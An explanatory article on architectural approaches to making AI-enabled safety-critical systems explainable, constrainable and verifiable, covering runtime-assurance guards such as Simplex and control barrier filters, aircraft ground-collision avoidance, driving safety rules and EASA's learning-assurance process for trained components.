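# Architectural features that keep AI-enabled systems explainable, constrainable and verifiable

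## What determinism is, and what explaining, constraining and verifying require

An AI-enabled system is a machine or computer program in which artificial intelligence does part of the work, such as a drone that picks its landing spot from camera images or a car that steers itself through traffic. The AI part is usually a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Safety engineers have long gained confidence in flight controls and reactor shutdown systems by knowing in detail how the software works, but a trained neural network gives them little of that knowledge. Its behaviour depends on millions or even billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. Nobody has a strong method to guarantee that a network that succeeds on those examples will also succeed on all similar ones.

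Architecture is the way engineers divide a system into parts and decide which parts can send data or commands to which others. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby write that architecture serves to stop a fault in one part from spreading, to identify the parts on which safety depends, and to keep those parts simple enough to examine. A well-chosen architecture may therefore let engineers explain, limit and check a system's critical behaviour even when one part is opaque or behaves differently on every run. Safety engineers, regulators and AI developers disagree about how far it can do so.

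### Hazards, failures and critical functions

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian too fast to stop. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby follow their field's standard vocabulary, in which a fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken sensor or a mistake in the code. An error is the resulting wrong value inside the system, which other parts may still catch before the system fails. Some failures are safe because they do no harm, as when a train fails and comes to a halt. Accidents can also happen without a broken part, when parts that each meet their own requirements interact in a way that nobody foresaw.

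A critical function is one whose failure can cause serious harm, so its builders must show that failures are rare. In a car, braking is a critical function, unlike playing music. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure should not happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of a given type, which for a modern type means 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Bloomfield and Rushby derive from this a maximum failure rate of about one per billion hours, which is far too low for testing alone to demonstrate.

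### Four properties behind one word

People often call conventional software "deterministic" to distinguish it from machine learning. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, records this loose usage in a glossary and notes that a "frozen" model, one that stops learning before it enters service, may also be deterministic if it runs on suitable hardware. The loose usage conflates repeatable output, bounded timing, predictable behaviour on new inputs, and human understanding, although a system can have any one of these without the others.

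Determinism in the strict sense is repeatability: the same input and starting state always give the same output. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines it similarly in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). It lists predictability separately, as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of a model of a system, not of the physical system, and that whether a model has it depends on what counts as input and behaviour. For example, a program that uses a random number to choose between two equally good routes is repeatable if the random number counts as input, but not if only the road map does. To replay a run, an engineer needs a record of that number.

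Timing predictability means that the output arrives within a known time. In a 2016 talk, Lee listed determinism and timeliness separately and cited the computer engineer Hermann Kopetz for the view that both are properties of models. A brake controller that always computes the right command but occasionally takes ten times as long is deterministic, yet it may brake too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Combining deterministic models can also produce a nondeterministic one. According to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, this happens in cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.

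How a system will behave on an input that it has never met is a further matter. A trained model that runs on deterministic code, and no longer learns, is simply a function from inputs to outputs. Yet the flexibility of neural networks also allows that function to jump, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) warns, so that two nearly identical images produce quite different outputs. EASA's term for the absence of such jumps is stability:

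$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs. If the inputs differ by less than $\delta$, the outputs must differ by less than $\varepsilon$. For a camera image, $\delta$ might cap the total change in pixel values. The condition is useful but falls well short of correctness, since a classifier that labels every image "clear road" satisfies it. Bloomfield and Rushby object to much of the research on robustness for this reason. They argue that a car needs accurate perception.

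Finally, human understanding is a person's grasp of why the system acts as it does. A system can be repeatable without being understood. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If engineers freeze such a classifier and run it on suitable hardware, it will give the same photograph the same label every time, even if that means labelling a dog in the snow as a bear. Repeating the test does not reveal the reliance on snow, so engineers have to look for it by other means, such as swapping the backgrounds. Freezing is still useful because the function that engineers test is then the one that goes into service. EASA's Issue 02 excludes models that keep learning in operation. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment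 until August 2026, extends the guidance to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

The opposite case is a planner that samples hundreds of candidate paths at random and takes the best one it happens to find. Two runs from the same junction may give different paths at different speeds. Now put a few lines of conventional code between the planner and the motor. The planner requests a speed $v$, and the limiter passes on

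$$u = \min(v, v_{\max})$$

Whatever $v$ is, $u$ never exceeds $v_{\max}$. The proof does not depend on how the planner chose $v$, so it holds even if the planner is random or opaque. In the formal models that *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents, one starting state may likewise lead to several final states, and the modeller adds tests where the behaviour must be restricted. If a proof covers every permitted outcome, it holds for whichever one occurs. The inequality bounds only the command, though. To bound the car's true speed, engineers need further assumptions about hills, brakes and the motor's response, and even a bound on true speed does not prevent collisions.

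### Explaining, constraining and verifying as tests

Explaining a system means saying why a critical action occurred. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. Its engineers can explain the braking if they can trace it to what the sensors registered, what the software inferred, and which part issued the command. This requires records, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may therefore itself count as a critical function. They point to the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively. Determinism helps because engineers can replay the recorded inputs and reproduce the braking. If the braking came from an opaque network, however, they still can't learn the reason for it from the replay. Regulators use the term more broadly. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, takes explainability to cover whatever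 users, organisations and authorities need in order to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

Constraining a system means keeping its actions within a stated limit. Equipment must be able to measure the limit, and some part of the system must be able to enforce it. A geofence, a boundary in the air that a drone must not cross, meets both conditions because a conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and a conventional guidance system can override the AI if the drone strays. An instruction such as "drive considerately" has to be translated into distances and speeds before it can serve as a limit.

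To verify is to show that the limit holds. Engineers keep this apart from validation, and the National Academies put the difference as a pair of questions: did the builders build the system correctly, and did they build the right system? Bloomfield and Rushby split verification into three tasks, which the speed limiter illustrates:

- *Intent*: the specification must satisfy the requirement, given stated assumptions about the environment. Does a cap on the command really cap the speed of the car?
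- *Correctness*: the code must do what the specification lays down.
- *Innocuity*: anything else in the software, such as the unused parts of a library, must have no unacceptable effect.

Determining whether $v_{\max}$ is low enough for a street full of children requires validation, because proofs about the code cannot answer that question.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Engineers can verify a geofence even if they can't explain why the AI flew towards it, and investigators can fully explain a crash that the system had no safeguards to prevent.

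### The parts of a self-driving car

A pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a self-driving car. The car's sensors supply camera images, radar echoes and distances from lidar, which measures with laser light. Perception software turns these readings into objects, such as a person, a parked van and a red light, and adds them to the world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this model into a local model, which records what objects are present and where they are now, and a domain model, which describes how such objects behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction time. The software can use both to predict where the pedestrian will be in two seconds. Action selection then chooses a manoeuvre, perhaps slowing down to let the pedestrian cross, and calculates the brake and steering commands.

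All the software so far belongs to the primary component, the capable and usually AI-based part that normally decides what the system does. It sends commands intended for the actuators, the devices that physically work the brakes, steering and accelerator. Before a command reaches them, a separate part called the guard checks the proposed action, or the state of the car, and can block, change or override the command. When the guard rejects the primary component, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler controller or action such as braking to a stop in the lane.

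AI can be used in few or many of these places. A typical architecture reproduced by the National Academies has eight computer-vision components in perception alone. The downstream parts that merge their outputs, plan the path and control the car may be learned or conventional. The guard also depends on perception. If it uses the same world model as the primary component, and perception has missed the pedestrian, it will let the fatal command through. Engineers can make the task easier by narrowing the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. A car restricted to motorways in dry daylight faces fewer hazards than one for city streets, but the restriction helps only if the car can detect when it has left those conditions.

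### How much to trust the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange approaches along a spectrum, according to how much the argument for a system's safety relies on its AI behaving well. At the "dependability" end, engineers treat the AI as an untrusted part and rely entirely on guards and backups whose workings they understand. At the "trustworthiness" end, the argument relies fully on the AI, so developers train, analyse, test and restrict it until they can vouch for it directly. The labels can be confusing, because specialists in dependable systems normally treat the two words as synonyms.

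The paper openly takes a position near the dependability end of the spectrum. It argues that strong assurance requires knowing why a component works, which it considers infeasible at present for learned components. But avoiding AI entirely is hard in a car, because a guard has to know where pedestrians are, and perception without AI gives only a crude picture. The paper therefore envisages layers of guards. The first may itself use AI to perceive the road, and behind it are simpler or differently built guards, down to a last one that engineers can build and assure by conventional means.

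In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) relate the choice to how much of the system is AI, on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". They observe that as the share grows, attention tends to move from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe, and they think the opposite is needed.

EASA starts closer to trustworthiness. In its 2026 paper, it asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, and holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. But it also accepts that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This exception is a dependability argument within a trustworthiness framework, and practical schemes will probably continue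 to mix the two.

This leads to five views on where engineers should focus their effort. In the first, they should put an assured guard around an untrusted AI component and rely on the guard for safety. In the second, they should assure the learned component itself, through its data, training and tests. In the third, they should let AI produce only checkable outputs, which conventional software can test for correctness without relying on whatever produced them. In the fourth, they should make the computing platform repeatable, punctual and partitioned, so that a fault in one program can neither corrupt nor delay another. In the fifth, they should accept or reject the whole system based on its measured record.

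## First view: put an assured guard around an untrusted AI component

Supporters of this view want safety to depend on a part small enough for engineers to understand completely. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha argued that a system can get its performance from a complicated program that nobody fully trusts, provided that a simple, reliable program can take over in time. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, by Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student can drive badly as long as the instructor can step in before the car hits anything.

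*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) develops the argument in detail. Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe by checking and correcting it while it operates, instead of proving the primary component correct beforehand. As with the speed limiter, a proof about the guard remains valid when developers retrain the AI or replace it with a larger model. The guard's task is also simpler. A driving AI has to balance speed, comfort and progress along the route, but a guard against collisions can ignore all of these. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about assuring learned components directly also support this approach. Hobbs and colleagues are a little more cautious about the guard. They say it should increase confidence in safety, but they still want some confidence in the primary component.

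### The Simplex architecture, step by step

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and co-workers developed in the 1990s. It has a primary component, a fallback, and a guard made up of a monitor and a switch. In a car, one cycle might last a tenth of a second:

1. The primary component reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The fallback calculates its own command for the same situation, so that it is ready to take over.
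3. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the car by the next check.
4. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from there, the switch passes the proposed command to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.
5. Once the fallback is in control, the switch applies a separate rule to decide when the primary component may drive again.

The guard has to act before something unsafe happens, because a moving vehicle needs time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can save it. The guard therefore has to keep the system inside its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

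Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set precisely. Let $U$ be the unsafe states, $\beta(s)$ the fallback's action in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows from action $a$. The recoverable set $R$ is the largest set for which

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \cap U = \varnothing$$

In words, the fallback never takes the system out of $R$, and $R$ contains no unsafe states. The switch rejects any action $a$ for which $f(s,a)$ lies outside $R$. By induction, a system that starts in $R$ stays safe, because accepted actions keep it in $R$ by the switching rule and fallback actions keep it there by the definition of $R$.

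For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set has a simple formula. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $b$ the braking deceleration. The car can stop in time if

$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 m before the brakes act and 33.3 m while braking, so it needs 43.3 m to stop. A guard that checks every 0.1 s must add the 2 m the car covers between checks, so it has to act when the obstacle is 45.3 m away.

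If the guard waits until the distance is 40 m, nothing has visibly gone wrong yet, but the delay uses up 10 m and leaves only 30 m for braking. The car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The calculation also depends on its assumptions. On a wet road where braking slows the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 76.7 m to stop, and a guard set for a dry road would act much too late. Hobbs and colleagues recommend modelling such uncertainty as a bounded disturbance and requiring safety for every disturbance within the bound. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but the guard has to act earlier.

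For an aircraft or a walking robot, the recoverable set rarely has such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the methods scale poorly and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the guard can simulate the fallback during operation and check that it reaches a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. Simulation works better for complicated systems, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

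### Handing control back, and NASA's proofs

In early versions of Simplex, the primary component stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Returning control automatically is more useful, but a guard that does so the moment the danger passes may switch back and forth rapidly. Musau and colleagues, who tested Simplex on a model car, required the AI to propose safe commands for 25 consecutive control periods, or 1.25 seconds, before it could drive again.

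NASA researchers have proved when such switching is safe. In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, modelled Simplex for drones in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Let $S$ be the safety property, $M$ the condition under which the primary component may keep control, and $G$ a condition from which the fallback can take over. Their rule guarantees that $S$ always holds if engineers prove three things:

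- At the start, $S$ holds, together with $M$ or $G$.
- From any safe state, however the primary component behaves between checks, $S$ still holds afterwards, together with $M$ or $G$.
- From any state in which $G$ holds, the fallback preserves $S$ for as long as it runs.

For control to return automatically, engineers must also prove that $M$ holds again whenever the fallback gives up control. A separate rule shows only that some run of the fallback restores $M$ after it is lost, not that every run does.

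The proofs also showed a limit on how long the guard can wait between checks. In one example, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. While doing the proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that it works only if the interval between checks is no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum to its minimum speed. In another example, a drone must move sideways to avoid oncoming traffic, and the interval must be shorter than the time it needs to move the required distance.

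These proofs treat the primary component as a black box, except that the examples assume a maximum speed. Engineers must therefore ensure that the motors, or some other trusted part, enforce that limit. The paper does not address the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry.

### Filtering the command instead of switching

A Simplex guard either accepts the AI's command or replaces it entirely. A control barrier function filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states, where "safe" again means that the system can stay out of danger from then on. At each moment, the filter solves

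$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{AI}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $u_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's proposal and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that the actuators receive. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. Far from danger, $h$ may therefore fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

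The same car shows how this works. Ignoring the braking delay for simplicity, let $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after a full stop, and let $\alpha(h) = kh$ with $k$ equal to 1 per second. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the AI may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 53.3 m it may no longer accelerate. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s at 45 m, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², and at 33.3 m it requires the full 6 m/s². If the AI is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

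The filter works only if at least one available command satisfies the condition at every moment. Full braking does so here. But if an engineer chose $h = d$, its rate of change would be $-v$ whatever the brakes did at that moment, so the filter could not affect it by changing the command. Finding a good $h$ is the main difficulty of the method.

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simulated vehicle that was approaching a wall while its primary component commanded full acceleration. Switching alternated between the requested command and full braking, whereas filtering reduced the acceleration gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe region. Switching is easier to compute and suits a fallback that engineers can test as one fixed manoeuvre. Filtering is smoother, but it requires derivatives and an optimisation at every step, and engineers should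 still provide a fallback in case the optimisation finds no solution. The Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, uses filtering to prevent collisions between small robots that run code submitted by outside users, so its operators don't check each program in advance.

In reinforcement learning, a guard that blocks or replaces unsafe actions is often called a shield. A shield may work by switching or filtering, and developers can use it during training as well as in operation. Some researchers generate shields automatically from rules written in formal logic, but to do this they generally have to simplify the world into a finite number of states.

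A less obvious drawback of shielding during training is that a controller that learns from corrected actions may continue to need constant correction. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless it is continually corrected. In some training runs, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. In others, the controller received a large penalty for proposing an unrecoverable action, and the run then ended safely. The researchers then tested the controllers without the fallback from 1,000 random starting positions. Controllers that had learned from replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, and those that had received penalties did so in none. The result held for both learning algorithms tested. It doesn't show that shields are unsafe, since the test removed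 them.

### Black-Box Simplex and Neural Simplex

Traditional Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. This can be difficult for the sophisticated controllers that work best in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the fallback's plans during operation.

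At each step, the primary component proposes a command, and the fallback adds further commands that should lead to lasting safety. The guard simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the guard stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the guard discards it and continues with the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the primary component and the fallback propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the guard never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the primary component keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands and the fallback and guard find a safe plan whenever one exists.

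They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from a two-aircraft collision-avoidance system, which they had adapted for larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to maintain 1,500 feet of separation, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

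The guard also interfered less when the networks were already safe. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which required large detours. The guarded version let them come as close as 1,600 feet and kept them closer to their planned routes.

A margin of half a foot is convincing only in a simulation without wind or sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues addressed such uncertainty in a separate experiment with simulated robots, where the guard calculated every position the robots might reach. The calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop. With Black-Box Simplex, engineers don't need to trust the fallback, but they still have to trust the guard's software and its model of the vehicle.

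Neural Simplex retains a proven fallback and adds a way to correct the AI. While the fallback is in control, the neural network keeps proposing actions. A simulator works out what each action would have done, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. The network can then take over again with less risk of repeating its mistake.

Phan and colleagues first tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without its guard from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Continuing the original training with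 three million more samples helped less, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met.

Their other test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once given, so the fallback can only switch off the pump, and the guard must reject an excessive dose before the patient receives it. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. Retraining in service would still be hard to certify in aviation, since EASA's Issue 02 excludes models that keep learning in operation.

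### Guards in service

The most successful guard of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is used on fighter aircraft flown by human pilots. It prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the F-16 version rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

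In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Combat Command reports that, before deployment, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

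The system is still spreading. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would soon receive it. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple guard can protect a system whose primary component nobody can verify, in this case the pilot. But the ground is an unusually easy hazard to guard against, because it doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance, unlike the pedestrians that a guard for a car has to detect.

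ASTM International published the standard F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in such aircraft. It builds on Simplex, and a second version, from 2021, also allows filters.

The F3269 architecture allows several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify, but their commands can conflict. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore cross an airspace boundary to avoid hitting a hill. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integration greatly increases cost and development time.

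For cars, the best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines safe distances and the response required when a car gets too close. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

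$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

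If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 22 m behind. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to 27 m. The choice of limits therefore matters as much as the formula, because cautious limits leave large gaps that other drivers may fill and relaxed ones leave some real emergencies outside the guarantee. The rules aim only to stop the car from causing a collision, so another driver can still run into it.

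*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the approach to systems that use foundation models, which are large AI models trained for many tasks. These models would interpret scenes and suggest plans, and a Simplex layer would supervise the separate learned controller that operates the vehicle. The paper is a research agenda, so the evidence for guards still comes mainly from narrower systems such as Auto GCAS.

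### Costs, and the replies to them

A cautious guard may leave the AI in control for little of the time. Musau and colleagues measured this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They trained four AI controllers on an empty track and added obstacles in simulation. The controller that steered from camera images was in control 78% of the time at 0.5 m/s and 38% at 1.5 m/s. The share fell from 43% to 9% for a controller trained by reinforcement learning to complete laps quickly.

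There were 93 collisions in 1,440 simulated runs. More than half occurred at the highest speed with two of the controllers, and the researchers eliminated these by making the guard look further ahead. The researchers had not formally verified the fallback or the switching logic, so the collisions do not contradict the Simplex proof, but they do show how much protection a system can lose without that verification. The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the AI was in control for only about 9% to 26% of the time on average.

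This was partly because the physical track was narrow and the guard assumed that the car would hold the same steering angle for a full second. Musau and colleagues want to replace this assumption with a prediction of how the AI would steer. A fallback that can recover from more situations would also help, because it lets the guard wait longer. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallbacks that cover the largest possible safe region and return the system to normal operation by a deadline.

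False alarms can be just as damaging, because people switch off a guard that interrupts them without reason. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt it or turn it off.

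In 1995, researchers studied how late an automatic recovery should begin by asking pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. Acting this late reduces false alarms but leaves less room for error. The right balance depends on the system. A lift door should reopen even when its sensor may not have detected a person, since a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

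Sudden interventions such as full braking can frighten passengers, and repeated switching wears out the actuators. Filtering is the main remedy, and engineers can also blend the two commands near the boundary or delay the return of control. None of these helps when the only safe action is abrupt, as when a pedestrian steps out just ahead.

Finally, a guard adds hardware and software that can fail or be attacked, and certifying the system then requires more evidence. Hobbs and colleagues accept this and advise against a guard where a simple controller could do the whole job, or where engineers can exhaustively verify the primary component. They recommend one when a critical function needs a complex or neural controller that cannot be certified by conventional means.

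## Second view: assure the learned component itself

Auto GCAS does not need a camera to locate the ground, because its designers stored the shape of the terrain in advance. Many of the tasks that aviation companies want to give to AI cannot rely on stored data in this way. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists spotting other aircraft by camera, recognising a runway during landing and detecting obstacles on a drone's delivery pad. A guard that checked whether an image contained another aircraft would itself have to recognise aircraft, so its designers would face the same problem. Supporters of the second view conclude that engineers must be able to trust the learned component to a stated degree, and that they can establish this trust by controlling its data, training and tests.

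Authorities have approved ordinary software on similar terms for decades. Developers write down requirements, trace the code to them, and review and test their work more strictly when a failure could do more harm. Engineers call this development assurance. Manufacturers rely on it instead of running a flight-control program for a billion hours before certification.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts machine learning with conventional software, which people design so that others can read and audit it. In machine learning, training produces a design that nobody can follow directly or trace to the aircraft's requirements.

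EASA's substitute is learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as everything developers must do to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that they have enough confidence that the component reaches its required performance. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the data and from tests on examples not used in training.

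### Learning assurance, from operating domain to service

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. For learned components, EASA draws a W, which is two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers prepare data, train a model, such as a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, and verify it. In the second, they turn the trained model into software and hardware for the aircraft and verify the result again.

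Developers start with the operating domain, which EASA describes at two levels. The description of the whole system might cover altitude, time of day and weather. The description of the learned component adds whatever affects its input, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. The ranges can depend on one another, and the component's may be narrower than the system's, for example if the network performs poorly in fog. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA prescribes no tools for writing these descriptions. They propose a table format, and they want the component's table to record both the limits of each range and how often each value occurs.

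The domain then determines the data requirements. EASA asks developers to specify the accuracy, resolution, origin and labelling of the data, and to show that they are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole domain, while representative data contain each condition in the right proportion. For an aircraft that will mostly fly in Spain, a collection with no landings in rain is incomplete, and one in which half the images show snow is unrepresentative.

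One way EASA suggests checking completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. If developers divide five parameters into ten ranges each, they get 100,000 boxes. Ten parameters give 10 billion, most of which will stay empty however long the aircraft collects images. EASA accepts that assessing completeness usually takes several methods and much expert judgement.

Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set for the final check. In safety-related work, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. That rule is not enough for video, because two frames from the same landing are different data points but look almost identical, so developers should put all frames from a flight in the same set. If the model fails the final check and they change the data or the training, they may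 also need a new test set, because they may otherwise end up tuning the model to the old one.

Before training, developers record the type of model, the training procedure and the performance they expect. They must also show that they can repeat the process with similar results. EASA further asks for a bound on how much worse the model might do in service than in development. One classical bound from statistics is

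$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The flexibility of the model family is $d$, roughly the number of examples that it could fit however someone labelled them. With a million examples, $d$ = 10,000 and $\delta$ = 1%, the bound is 23 percentage points, which is useless for landing an aircraft. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

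A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the bound no longer depends on the model's flexibility. With $n$ independent test examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 100,000 examples and the same $\delta$, this margin is about half a percentage point. The calculation assumes that the test examples come from the same conditions as the flights, which is why so much of the process concerns data.

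To verify the trained model, developers measure its average score and also test it against each requirement. They add noise like that of a real sensor, and try rare conditions, inputs from outside the domain and images altered to fool the network. They also check whether small changes in the training data or the random starting weights would have produced a very different model.

Engineers then have to move the model to the aircraft's computer. They freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training, and convert the rest to a format the processor can run. If the conversion stores numbers with fewer digits, the network's estimate of the runway edge may shift by a pixel or two. EASA expects developers to set a tolerance beforehand, rerun the test data on the converted model, and explain any difference. It also warns that existing hardware guidance does not account for some features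 of graphics processors, such as complex interference between tasks.

Once the aircraft is in service, operators need to know when conditions have left the domain or drifted from the training data, perhaps because airports have repainted their runways. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records (*Navigating the Runway*). Developers retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

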